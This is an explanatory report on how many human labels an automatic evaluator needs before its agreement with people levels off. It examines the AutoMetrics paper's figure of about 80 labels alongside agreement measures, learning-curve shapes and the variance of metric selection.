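# How many human labels an automatic evaluator needs before its agreement with people levels off

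## What does it mean for an evaluator's agreement with people to level off?

An automatic evaluator scores or ranks an AI system's outputs in place of a human rater. Developers use evaluators because human rating is slow and expensive, and they check them against human ratings because they want to reproduce human judgement. As Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, early evaluators counted the words that a generated text shared with a reference text. Later ones compared numerical representations of meaning, and the newest use a large language model to judge the text. Many evaluators also learn from human judgements, so developers have to decide when collecting more would stop helping.

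A team building a trip-planning assistant might have a few dozen plans that users rated from 1 to 5, and want a score that ranks new plans as those users would. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a nearly identical case, using 37 of 72 rated travel plans to fit its evaluator. It treats travel planning as an out-of-distribution task because none of the 48 ready-made metrics in its collection was designed to assess it. Some of those metrics were designed for sentence simplification, so that task was in-distribution.

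### Evaluators and labels

The team could use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score a plan or choose between two. The prompt often contains a rubric, a list of criteria such as "keeps to the budget". The model's weights stay fixed, but the team can use the human ratings to revise the rubric, add rated plans to the prompt as examples, or fit a small statistical model that adjusts the judge's scores to match human ones (calibration). AutoMetrics mostly takes this approach. A language model writes criteria and scores outputs against them, and a regression on the human ratings sets the weight of each criterion.

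A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to give each output a numerical score. It usually trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking which one a person preferred. Training pushes the preferred output's score above the other's. Ryan and colleagues estimate that this typically takes thousands of labels, in which case the travel team couldn't use a reward model unless it started from someone else's.

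Or the team could fine-tune a scoring model, which means training an existing language model further to predict the human rating directly. Ryan and colleagues did this with a small model, ModernBERT-large, to compare with their own method. Prometheus, an open-source evaluator that scores text against a user's rubric, is also a fine-tuned model. According to *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026), its developers reported performance comparable to GPT-4's when it had a rubric and a reference answer.

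A label is one human judgement of one item. It may be a rating, a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two outputs. Ryan and colleagues also used behaviour, namely whether a programmer accepted or rejected a suggested code edit. Counts of different kinds of label do not convert neatly into one another. Forty plans with ratings imply an order for up to 780 pairs of plans, while forty preference labels give forty pairs. (The 780 are nowhere near 780 independent facts, since they all come from the same forty ratings.)

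### Measuring agreement

In this report, agreement means how closely the evaluator's scores or choices match human ones on items not used to fit it. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, which is the share of output pairs where the evaluator and the human prefer the same output. Random guessing gives 50%.

Kendall's tau uses the same comparison on a different scale. Suppose users rate five travel plans, A to E, at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an evaluator gives them 0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Five plans make ten pairs. The evaluator puts B above A and D above C, against the users' order, and gets the other eight pairs right. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs:

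tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Tau runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, with 0 for chance. Without ties, it is twice the pairwise accuracy, minus one, so the 80% here becomes 0.6. This conversion makes published taus easier to interpret, since they can look low. With one of their two language models, Ryan and colleagues got taus from 0.145 to 0.382 on their five main tasks. Ignoring ties, that means about 57% to 69% of pairs were in the right order.

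Ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties, which make agreement harder to measure. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example with six items that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets six pairs wrong because it separates items that people tied. Tau-b, the common variant of Kendall's tau, gives the two metrics nearly equal scores (0.78 and 0.77), and some variants that drop human ties give the worse metric a perfect 1.0. Pairwise accuracy with credit for correct ties gives 93% and 60%. Comparing two learning curves drawn in "Kendall's tau" therefore requires knowing which variant each one uses.

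For labels that fall into categories, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned categories at random while keeping their own proportion of each. If users give a thumbs up to 90% of travel plans, an evaluator that approves every plan agrees with them 90% of the time. Its p_e is also 0.9, so its kappa is zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, reports a less extreme case in which raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

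Some published gaps between raw agreement and kappa may arise partly because the two were computed on different items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, the judge with the highest kappa had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The paper attributes the gap to chance. But if both figures described the same items, chance agreement would have to be about 69%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the labels as balanced between first answer, second answer and tie. The raw figure leaves out the items that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, and this probably explains much of the gap.

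### The learning curve

A learning curve plots agreement against the number of labels used for fitting. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) define each point on the curve as the evaluator's average performance on new data across all the training sets of that size that could have been drawn. The result from a single training set can be far from that average. In practice, researchers draw several random subsets of each size, fit the evaluator on each, and test it on human labels held out from fitting.

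A plateau is the part of the curve where further labels bring no gain that matters or can be measured. Those are separate conditions, and much depends on the shape of the curve. One candidate is a power law that approaches a limit:

agreement = c − a·N^(−b)

The limit is c, a sets how far below the limit the curve starts, and b sets how fast the gap closes. With the invented values c = 0.40, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, and agreement measured in tau, the gap at 20 labels is 0.6 divided by the square root of 20, or 0.134, which leaves a tau of 0.266. Each fourfold increase in labels halves the gap.

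The other candidate is a straight line in the logarithm of N, which rises by the same amount each time N quadruples and has no limit. The line in this table passes through the power law's values at 20 and 80 labels.

| Labels | Power law with a limit of 0.40 | Line in the logarithm of N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| 80 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 320 | 0.366 | 0.400 |
| 1,280 | 0.383 | 0.467 |

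On an ordinary axis, both curves seem to flatten. Under the power law, each label between 80 and 320 adds about an eighth as much agreement as a label between 20 and 80. Under the logarithmic line, it adds a quarter as much, so this curve also seems to level off, although it never does. Viering and Loog recommend a logarithmic axis because an ordinary one can hide small but real gains. On a logarithmic axis, the logarithmic line is straight, while the power law still bends.

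The logarithmic line cannot continue indefinitely, because tau cannot exceed 1. Viering and Loog rightly raise this objection against published claims of logarithmic growth. But the line in the table doesn't reach 1 until nearly 80 million labels, so the objection doesn't help the travel team work out what happens between 80 and 1,280 labels.

Past fits do not settle the curve's shape either. Viering and Loog find that a power law with a limit often fits best, but they call it only a good candidate. One study they review covered 121 datasets. In that study, 86 curves fitted one of the standard shapes well, and the best fit for 64 of those was an exponential, which approaches its limit faster than any power law. Those curves came from ordinary classification with decision trees, so they are only weak evidence about evaluators.

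Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, offers an explanation for the difference. He models learning as the gradual mastering of situations, and the curve is exponential if all situations are equally common but a power law if a few are common and a great many are rare. Travel requests look like the second case, because weekend breaks come up often and there are many rare requests, such as a sailing trip with a toddler and a dog. Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another, whereas a language model with a good deal of prior knowledge about travel generalises all the time. Still, his model gives a reason to expect a long tail of small gains where the requests are varied.

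Novikov also describes flat stretches that end. The word "plateau" goes back to an 1899 study in which trainee telegraphers stopped improving for a while and then improved again. Averaging can also produce a flat stretch. If agreement on one task stops rising at 50 labels and agreement on another only starts to rise at 500, the average is flat in between, though neither task levels off and then rises again.

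### Why a curve looks flat

Different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, as Novikov stresses, so a flat curve alone does not show why an evaluator's agreement with people has leveled off. This could happen for three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

Agreement may level off because the method can't use more data. By default, AutoMetrics ends with a weighted sum of five metrics. Once the weights are about right, another hundred ratings will usually change them little. Ryan and colleagues report that performance levels off after about 80 labels "with the current architecture", but allow that a more sophisticated method might keep improving. A team that wants to get past this kind of plateau needs a different evaluator.

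Agreement may also level off because people disagree with each other too much for any evaluator to score higher. This limit is called the ceiling, and a later section explains how to calculate it. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). That gap leaves little room for improvement, so a flat learning curve would not be surprising, though the check covered only 90 items.

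Disagreement among people is also too easily blamed for a judge's low agreement with them. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), expert annotators reached a mean kappa of 0.724 with one another, and the judge, GPT-5.4, reached 0.48 against their majority vote. That score looks better against 0.724 than against 1.0, but the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591, so higher agreement with those labels was possible. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a mean pairwise correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them could not explain a judge falling well short of that level.

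The remaining cause is a test too small to show the gain. In the five-plan example, one pair switching between agreement and disagreement moves tau by 0.2, which is more than the whole rise in the invented power law from 20 labels to 1,280. Real tests are larger, but the gains are small. From 80 to 320 labels, that power law rises by 0.034 in tau, or about 1.7 percentage points of pairwise accuracy. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the method that needed the fewest human labels still took about 1,970 to estimate a judge's agreement rate to an interval 7 points wide. A test of fixed size needs fewer labels, but still hundreds, because its interval doesn't have to stay valid however often the results are checked.

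A measured curve can dip where the true one rises. According to *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), this happens mainly when researchers make few validation runs at each size, or once the curve has reached a plateau. If agreement goes up and down between 80 and 160 labels, a team therefore has little evidence about whether agreement has stopped growing.

### What the labels are for

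A team needs human labels for three jobs. Some are used to fit the evaluator, by setting the regression weights, training the model or serving as examples in the prompt. Others are used to choose its settings, such as which rubric to keep or how many metrics to combine. The rest are used to test the result, and they only work for this if they haven't been used for the other two jobs, because an evaluator picked for doing best on certain labels will look better on those labels than it is.

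Ryan and colleagues compared designs on a development set and made no design decisions from the test set. Their figure of about 80 labels counts only those used for fitting. They had already chosen the method's default settings on development data from three collections of 360, 5,204 and 20,324 items, and they measured the curves on separate test sets from the same collections. Viering and Loog note that the best settings can depend strongly on N, so a curve drawn with one fixed set of them may be too low at some values of N.

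Published label counts often include only the labels used for fitting. An LLM judge with a prompt written from scratch would have a count of zero, but its developers still need human labels to check whether it works. For the travel plans, using 37 of the 72 ratings for fitting left 35 for choosing settings and testing the result.

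## Where does the figure of about 80 examples come from?

The figure comes from one experiment in the AutoMetrics paper, which Ryan and colleagues posted on 19 December 2025 and then published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Three of the six authors work at Stanford and three at American Express. A 2026 American Express blog post, *When Human Feedback Is Scarce, How Do You Evaluate AI?*, also gives the figure but omits the paper's qualification that it applies to the current design. The qualification matters because AutoMetrics uses the same labels in several places, and some of those uses need very few.

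### From ratings to a score

AutoMetrics generates candidate metrics, retrieves others from a bank, fits a regression that selects and weights them all, and then writes a report.

To generate metrics, a language model compares outputs that people rated highly with outputs they rated poorly, and lists the differences. For travel plans, one difference was whether the itinerary was realistic about time and distance. Ten of these differences become single criteria, which an LLM judge scores from 1 to 5. Five more get a full rubric that describes what each score should look like. Two further judges use the labels more directly. The first has rated outputs in its prompt. To choose them, AutoMetrics sorts the labelled outputs into five bands by rating, draws examples from every band, tries five random sets and keeps the set that brings the judge closest to the human ratings. For the second, an optimiser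 called MIPROv2 rewrites the judge's instructions. This makes 17 candidate metrics.

Ryan and colleagues chose this mix after comparing eight ways of generating metrics on about 30 combinations of dataset and quality. One combination's results are probably a copying error, since the results for a medical dataset are identical to those for product descriptions with both language models. The error wouldn't affect the figure of 80, because neither dataset was in the data-size experiment.

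The second step adds existing metrics from the bank of 48, of which 29 compare an output with a reference text and 19 need no reference. They range from word-overlap measures and readability formulas to toxicity classifiers and reward models. Running all of them would be expensive, so a search model shortlists the metrics whose documentation best matches a description of the task. A language model then picks 30 metrics from the shortlist, which also includes the generated metrics.

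The developers of some metrics in the bank trained them on far more labels than an AutoMetrics user supplies. One reward model, GRM, learned from roughly 80,000 preference pairs. In Ryan and colleagues' example reports, the five metrics selected for chatbot answers and the five for code edits both include GRM and a second reward model, INFORM. These are two of the three tasks in the data-size experiment. When the full bank is available, then, 80 is the number of labels needed to pick and combine evaluators that may already have learned from tens of thousands of judgements by other people. However, over 25 runs with the language model Qwen3-32B, 103 of the 125 metrics that AutoMetrics selected were newly generated, and 20 were reward models.

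### The regression

By the third step, AutoMetrics may have 30 metric scores for each labelled output and only a few dozen labelled outputs. Ordinary regression works badly here, because with nearly as many weights as ratings it can fit the ratings almost perfectly by chance. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares instead. They first standardise each metric so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let X be the table of standardised scores, with a row for each output and a column for each metric, and let y be the list of human ratings. With a single component, partial least squares finds

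w* = the w of length 1 that maximises cov(Xw, y)²

and then calculates

t = Xw*

ŷ = βt, where β = (t·y) / (t·t)

Xw is a weighted sum of the metrics for each output, and w* is the set of weights that maximizes this sum's covariance with the human ratings. Fixing the length of w stops the method from raising the covariance just by making every weight bigger. The last line converts the sum, t, into a predicted rating, ŷ, without changing the order of the outputs, so it doesn't affect Kendall's tau.

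The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances, so the best weights are proportional to each metric's covariance with the ratings. If three metrics correlate with the ratings at 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The method can run on so few labels because it estimates only one number per metric and ignores how the metrics overlap. But it therefore counts overlapping metrics twice. In the published travel example, the two heaviest metrics are a rubric called "Cultural and Local Integration" and a criterion called "Cultural and Local Experiences", which sound like much the same thing.

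AutoMetrics runs this regression twice. After the first fit, it keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, whether positive or negative. After the second, it drops any generated metric with a negative weight, because the language model wrote those criteria so that higher scores would mean higher quality. With one component, the second fit doesn't change the ratios between the remaining weights, so the labels mainly affect which five metrics are kept. The weights in the travel example range only from 0.162 to 0.196, which makes the final score close to a plain average. This is a reason to expect an early plateau, because once there are enough labels to pick five good metrics out of 30, more labels can improve the regression only slightly.

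The fourth step is a report that lists the selected metrics, their weights and their correlation with the human ratings. It includes a warning if the correlation is not statistically significant.

### How well AutoMetrics agrees with people

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on five tasks with two language models. This table shows Kendall's tau on held-out labels, with 95% intervals over five runs. The existing metric is the metric in the bank that scored best on validation data, and the LLM judge uses Qwen3-32B.

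| Task | Best existing metric | Fine-tuned ModernBERT | LLM judge | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval (sentence simplification) | 0.246 ± 0.00 | 0.076 ± 0.08 | 0.294 ± 0.04 | 0.316 ± 0.02 | 0.321 ± 0.04 |
| HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) | 0.327 ± 0.00 | 0.039 ± 0.03 | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.342 ± 0.01 | 0.324 ± 0.01 |
| EvalGen (product descriptions) | 0.193 ± 0.00 | 0.054 ± 0.05 | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.382 ± 0.05 | 0.334 ± 0.06 |
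| RealHumanEval (code edits) | 0.138 ± 0.00 | 0.049 ± 0.06 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.160 ± 0.00 |
| CoGym (travel plans) | 0.074 ± 0.00 | 0.223 ± 0.20 | 0.276 ± 0.19 | 0.365 ± 0.08 | −0.034 ± 0.17 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics has the highest tau on every task. With GPT-4o-mini, it matches the best existing metric on chatbot answers and is no better than chance on travel plans. Changing the language model changed tau on travel plans by 0.4, more than the gap between the highest and lowest task scores with Qwen3-32B. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics generated with one language model do worse when another runs them. A team that switches models therefore has to refit the evaluator, but it can reuse the same labels.

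The LLM judge in the table uses no labels for fitting, so its scores show where a learning curve could have started. It reached 0.334 on chatbot answers, and AutoMetrics added only 0.008 there and 0.022 on sentence simplification. For both tasks, the judge's prompt contained the detailed scoring instructions given to the human raters. AutoMetrics gained more, between 0.09 and 0.12, on the three tasks where the prompt was a single question or a bare rating scale. The entire prompt for product descriptions was "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?" I suspect a page of written instructions would have provided part of the gain AutoMetrics got from labels there, though nobody ran that comparison.

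Labels also don't help if the metrics are unsuitable. MetaMetrics, an earlier method, fits decision trees to a fixed set of existing metrics. Even with training labels for the same tasks, it got a tau of −0.214 on product descriptions and −0.119 on travel plans, meaning its rankings disagreed with human rankings slightly more often than they agreed.

The fine-tuned ModernBERT also did poorly, but it was a weak baseline. Ryan and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in three passes over the data, in batches of 16. With the 57 product descriptions in the training set, that is about 12 updates, which gives a model little chance to learn. Its score of 0.039 on chatbot answers is harder to explain, since that dataset has 20,324 rated items, but they don't state how many they used for training.

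### How modest is the agreement?

Ryan and colleagues describe the result with 80 labels as "moderate correlation". The taus for product descriptions and code edits may understate the agreement, because these tasks have only two possible labels and tau-b cannot reach 1 when an evaluator gives such items finely graded scores. If half the labels are positive, a perfect evaluator gets about 0.71. If the paper used tau-b and the labels were evenly split, neither of which it confirms, 0.382 on product descriptions means that AutoMetrics ranked the better description higher in about 77% of the pairs where the labels differed, rather than the 69% given by the conversion without ties. For code edits, 0.145 becomes about 60%, which is still not much better than guessing.

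AutoMetrics is much better at detecting damage. Ryan and colleagues had a language model write worse versions of outputs from three of the datasets, and AutoMetrics gave the worse version a lower score in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. They also asked a colleague to rate simplified sentences, some deliberately damaged, and the colleague caught about 83% of the damage. So the evaluator might be good enough to catch a software update that ruins the travel plans, even if it often ranks two ordinary plans in the wrong order.

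### The 33.4% gain

The abstract reports a gain of up to 33.4% in Kendall's tau over an LLM judge, which the paper attributes to product descriptions. The results table doesn't support this figure. On product descriptions, tau rises from the judge's 0.272 to 0.382 with Qwen3-32B, a gain of 40%, and from 0.161 to 0.334 with GPT-4o-mini, a gain of 107%. No other task gives 33.4%, and "up to" is also wrong because the gain on code edits with Qwen3-32B is 480% (from a base close to zero). The December and ICLR versions have the same table and percentage, and American Express repeats the percentage. Perhaps someone wrote the GPT-4o-mini tau of 0.334 as a percentage, but that is a guess. It is safer to quote the taus.

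Even the taus for product descriptions are uncertain. The dataset has 100 items and 57 went into training, which left at most 43 for testing. The intervals for AutoMetrics and the LLM judge overlap. The best existing metric has an interval of ±0.00, which suggests that all five runs used the same test items. If so, the intervals reflect variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of test items. AutoMetrics scored between 0.47 and 0.50 on the development items with Qwen3-32B, depending on whether it could use the bank. It scored 0.382 on the test items.

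### The data-size experiment

To find out how many labels AutoMetrics needs, Ryan and colleagues used the three datasets that were large enough. SimpEval and HelpSteer2 are in-distribution, and RealHumanEval is out-of-distribution. They fitted AutoMetrics on 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 labels from each dataset, and also on 320 and 640 from HelpSteer2 and RealHumanEval. SimpEval has only 360 items, too few to train on 320 and still leave a useful test set. They tested AutoMetrics both with the full bank of metrics and with generated metrics only, and measured Kendall's tau on the full test set each time.

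They read all six curves as leveling off after about 80 labels and conclude that 80 to 100 are enough. They attribute most of the shortfall below 80 to the instability of fitting a regression to so few data points. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the regression, because a smaller training set also gives the language model fewer outputs to derive criteria from and leaves fewer examples for the judge's prompt.

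Ryan and colleagues leave out several details needed to check the result. They plot the individual trials and their average but give no table of values. They report five runs for their main results but don't say how many they did for this experiment. They also don't say which language model they used for it, or whether they used any labels for validation beyond the training sizes shown. Their public code includes scripts for scaling studies, according to their project page, so another team could rerun the experiment and publish the numbers.

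### Where the curve bends

The training sizes double at each step, so the experiment locates the point where agreement levels off only roughly. With some scatter between trials, agreement could seem to flatten at about 80 labels whether it actually stopped rising at 50 or at 130. I would put the point somewhere between 40 and 160. None of the training sets had 100 labels, so the upper end of "80 to 100" is not based on a measurement.

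The flat stretch is also short. For SimpEval it consists of one comparison, 80 labels against 160. The other two datasets have three doublings after 80, which is enough to give evidence against steep further growth. The invented logarithmic curve from the previous section would gain 0.10 in tau between 80 and 640 labels. That is a sixth of the height of the published plot, whose axis is marked from −0.2 to 0.4, so the gain would probably be visible in the average. The invented power-law curve would gain 0.043, which variation among the trials could easily hide. Many teams wouldn't pay for 560 more labels to gain 0.043, or about two percentage points of pairwise accuracy, so for their purposes the curve has levelled off, but the plot cannot show that agreement has stopped growing.

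The figure comes from only three datasets, and RealHumanEval provides less evidence than it seems to. It is the only out-of-distribution task in the experiment, and AutoMetrics reached just 0.145 to 0.160 on it in the main results, which leaves little room for the curve to show a slope. The two tasks that look most like a new product with a handful of users are travel plans and product descriptions. AutoMetrics never had 80 training labels on either, so saying that 80 would be enough for the travel team is an extrapolation.

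### Whose plateau is it?

Other experiments by Ryan and colleagues support their view that the plateau comes from their own method. The limit of five metrics, the most obvious possible cause, doesn't seem to explain it. On development data, allowing ten or twenty metrics helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For instance, going from five metrics to ten raised the score on SimpEval from 0.275 to 0.309 but lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 0.387 to 0.358.

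On HelpSteer2, a single metric did as well as five, with a tau of 0.393, and the result was the same in every run to two decimal places. Generated metrics differ from run to run, so the best metric was probably a ready-made one, most likely a reward model. If so, the learning curve for the full bank on this task mostly measures how many labels it takes to identify the best metric in the bank. That number can be small even if training a comparable reward model from scratch would take far more labels. The version with only generated metrics has no ready-made metrics to choose from, and it levelled off at a lower tau.

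Ryan and colleagues also don't compare their taus with the agreement between human raters on the same items, so it's unclear how much higher any evaluator could score on these tasks. A tau of 0.34 on chatbot answers could be close to the highest achievable value or far below it.

### Using the evaluator to improve an agent

Whether moderate agreement is good enough depends on the use. Ryan and colleagues tried AutoMetrics as a training signal on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools to serve simulated customers. They split its 50 airline tasks evenly between training and testing. The agent attempted each training task eight times, and they used the benchmark's automatic check of the outcome in place of a human label. AutoMetrics ended up with three metrics, which measured whether the agent applied membership benefits correctly, passed the customer to a human at the right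 moment, and followed airline policy. The combined score had a Kendall's tau of 0.247 with the true outcomes.

An optimiser called GEPA then revised the agent's prompts, guided either by AutoMetrics or by the true outcomes. The agent passed 60% of the test tasks before optimisation. After 2,000 attempts, it passed 72% with AutoMetrics (±6 points) and 68% with the true outcomes (±11). There were 25 test tasks, so the 12-point gain is three tasks and the lead over the true outcomes is one task. Even so, an evaluator with a low tau seems to have given the optimiser useful guidance.

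However, the case study is not evidence for the figure of 80. AutoMetrics had 200 labelled attempts from only 25 tasks. Ryan and colleagues warn that metrics built on so few tasks are likely to pick up quirks of those tasks. More attempts at the same 25 tasks would add labels without fixing this.

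## Why do results vary so much when there are few labels?

With few labels, an evaluator depends heavily on which items people happened to rate. Suppose the travel team had 400 rated plans, drew 20 at random, fitted an evaluator to them and repeated this a hundred times. The hundred evaluators would rank new plans differently, and on average they would agree with users less than an evaluator fitted on all 400 ratings. Statisticians split an evaluator's error into two parts, and both effects come from the part called variance.

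### Bias and variance

Take one new plan. Let f be the average rating that users would give it, and ŷ the rating that a fitted evaluator predicts. Over all the training sets of one size that the team could have drawn,

average of (ŷ − f)² = (average ŷ − f)² + average of (ŷ − average ŷ)²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error left in the average prediction. The second is the variance, which measures how far predictions scatter around their average. More labels shrink the variance but do little to reduce the bias of a given method. An LLM judge with a fixed prompt has no variance from labels because it doesn't use any, so its errors are mostly bias. A regression with 30 free weights can have little bias if the metrics are good, but it has a lot of variance at 20 labels. When an evaluator's agreement levels off because the method can't use more data, the variance has become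 small and the bias remains.

Evaluators whose weights are scattered evenly around those of a good evaluator agree with people less on average than the good one does, because agreement is highest at the ideal weights. Some plans end up in the wrong order when "keeps to the budget" gets too much weight, and others do when it gets too little. These errors don't cancel out when agreement is averaged across evaluators.

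A short calculation gives the size of the loss for a regression like the one in AutoMetrics, which weights each metric by its covariance with the ratings. Suppose there are p standardised metrics, uncorrelated with each other, and their best possible weighted sum correlates with the ratings at R. Each measured correlation contains a chance error with a variance of about 1/N. On new items, the fitted score then correlates with the ratings at roughly

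R² / √(R² + p/N)

With R = 0.5 and 30 metrics, this is 0.19 at 20 labels, 0.32 at 80 and 0.43 at 320. Variance causes the whole shortfall from 0.5. The number of metrics matters only relative to the number of labels, which is why statisticians worry about having many predictors and few observations. Thirty metrics with 60 labels do as well as ten metrics with 20 labels, if the ten contain all the useful information.

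### Thirty useless metrics

Now suppose that the true correlation between each of the 30 metrics and the ratings is zero. The measured correlations will still differ from zero by chance. With N labels, each has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, or 0.22 for 20 labels. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) works out how large the strongest of them gets. If the metrics are independent of each other, the strongest correlation times √N behaves like the largest absolute value among 30 draws from a standard normal distribution.

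The typical (median) value of that largest draw is the number m for which all 30 draws fall between −m and m half the time:

P(−m < Z < m)³⁰ = 0.5

so P(−m < Z < m) = 0.5^(1/30) = 0.977, and m = 2.28

The third column of this table is 2.28 divided by √N. The fourth is the same value converted to Kendall's tau, which varies less by chance. The last column shows how often a genuine metric, with a true correlation of 0.3, would be among the five with the largest weights if the other 29 metrics were useless.

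| Labels | Standard deviation of a chance correlation | Strongest of 30 | Strongest of 30, in tau | Genuine metric in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.37 | about half the time |
| 80 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.17 | about 90% |
| 320 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 | over 99% |

With 20 labels, the best of 30 useless metrics typically has a tau of 0.37 on the labels used to pick it, but its tau on new plans would be zero. That 0.37 is about as high as any tau AutoMetrics reached on held-out labels. With 80 labels, a genuine metric usually makes the top five, so picking metrics with this regression could plausibly stop being a serious problem at around that number.

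An ordinary significance test does little to rule out chance if it uses the same labels used to pick the metric. The chance that at least one of 30 independent useless metrics passes at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Fan and colleagues recommend comparing a result with the 90th or 95th percentile of what chance would produce after the same search. For the best of 30 metrics, the 95th percentile is a correlation of about 0.65 with 20 labels and 0.35 with 80, so a correlation of 0.5 found with 20 labels is within the range expected from chance.

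The calculation assumes that the metrics are independent, but real metrics overlap. For instance, the two "Cultural and Local" metrics in the travel example are together little more likely than one metric to produce a strong correlation by chance. If 30 metrics behave like ten independent ones, the strongest chance correlation with 20 labels falls modestly, from 0.51 to 0.41. Fan and colleagues also found that overlap made little difference in their simulations, but 500 of their 1,000 variables were still independent, which left many opportunities for a strong correlation to arise by chance. Overlap could matter more among 30 metrics that are all meant to measure the quality of a travel plan.

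Overlap also makes mistakes matter less, because picking the wrong one of two near-duplicates hardly changes the ranking. And if most of the metrics rise with quality, almost any positive weights will give a reasonable order. This may be why AutoMetrics levels off earlier than the formula for uncorrelated metrics suggests. The formula predicts that the correlation will rise from 0.32 to 0.43 between 80 and 320 labels, which is a rise of about 0.07 in tau for normally distributed scores, but Ryan and colleagues saw no clear rise after about 80 labels. However, when overlapping metrics correlate with the ratings by chance, they do so together, so one coincidence can fill several of the five places.

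AutoMetrics' results fit this account. On travel plans and product descriptions, the two smallest training sets, it had a higher tau on development data with generated metrics alone (0.433 and 0.503) than with the full bank (0.329 and 0.474). The same happened on code edits with 10 and 20 labels. Ryan and colleagues suggest that ready-made metrics are noisy predictors on out-of-distribution tasks and can correlate with the ratings by chance. Their software therefore leaves out the bank by default when a user supplies fewer than 80 labels. But leaving out the bank reduces the number of candidate metrics and probably also makes them better, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

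### Reducing variance without more labels

The simplest remedy is to start with fewer candidates. On travel plans, AutoMetrics had a tau of 0.385 when the retrieval step kept five metrics and 0.329 when it kept 30. On product descriptions, which had 20 more training labels, keeping five did worse than keeping 30 (0.414 against 0.474), presumably because the retrieval step had discarded useful metrics. A team should discard candidates for reasons that don't depend on the ratings, such as a description that doesn't match the task. Discarding candidates that correlate poorly with the same 20 labels still selects metrics by how well they fit those labels.

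How much this helps depends on how the team uses the candidates. If it picks the single best one, the risk comes from the strongest chance correlation, which rises slowly with the number of candidates. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) ran simulations with 60 observations and either 800 or 6,400 variables, and the calculation above puts the strongest chance correlation at about 0.43 and 0.50 for those two cases. If the team instead uses a weighted sum of all the candidates, the noise accumulates, and each useless metric adds as much noise as the one before.

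Shrinkage pulls the fitted weights towards a fixed value, usually zero, accepting some bias in return for less variance. Ridge regression, a common form, chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where X holds the metric scores, y the ratings, and a larger λ means more shrinkage. Multiplying every weight by the same factor wouldn't change the order of the plans. Ridge regression changes the order because it shrinks some combinations of weights more than others, above all the differences between overlapping metrics, which a small sample estimates badly. When λ is very large, the weights become proportional to each metric's covariance with the ratings, so AutoMetrics already uses the extreme form of this shrinkage. A team could go further and shrink towards equal weights, which need no labels at all once it has chosen the metrics.

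Combining several metrics also makes results vary less, because a bad metric that would ruin an evaluator on its own does limited damage when combined with others. On product descriptions, Ryan and colleagues got a tau of 0.353 ± 0.23 when AutoMetrics kept only its top metric and 0.474 ± 0.03 when it kept five.

Finally, a team can fit several evaluators and average the scores they give each plan. If each score has variance v between runs and any two runs have errors correlated at c, the average of k runs has variance

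v × (c + (1 − c)/k)

With c = 0.6, averaging five runs cuts the variance by about a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than 40%. Runs that use the same 20 labels are all affected by the chance peculiarities of those labels, so averaging mainly removes the randomness of training and of the language model. For trained models, it may not matter much which kind of randomness the runs differ in. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), language models that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of their training data, gave most of the benefit of averaging. By contrast, averaging the agreement figures of five separate evaluators gives a better estimate of how well a typical evaluator does, but doesn't improve any of them.

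### Where the variation comes from

Two runs of the same experiment can differ for several reasons, and a reported interval covers only those that changed between the runs.

| Source | What changes | When an interval covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Which items people rated | If each run draws a new training set |
| Training seed | Starting weights and the order of examples | If each run retrains with a new seed |
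| Sampling by the language model | The criteria it writes and the scores it gives | If each run calls the model again |
| Prompt wording | How the instructions to the judge are phrased | Rarely |
| Test split | Which items measure the agreement | If each run draws new test items, or the interval comes from resampling them |

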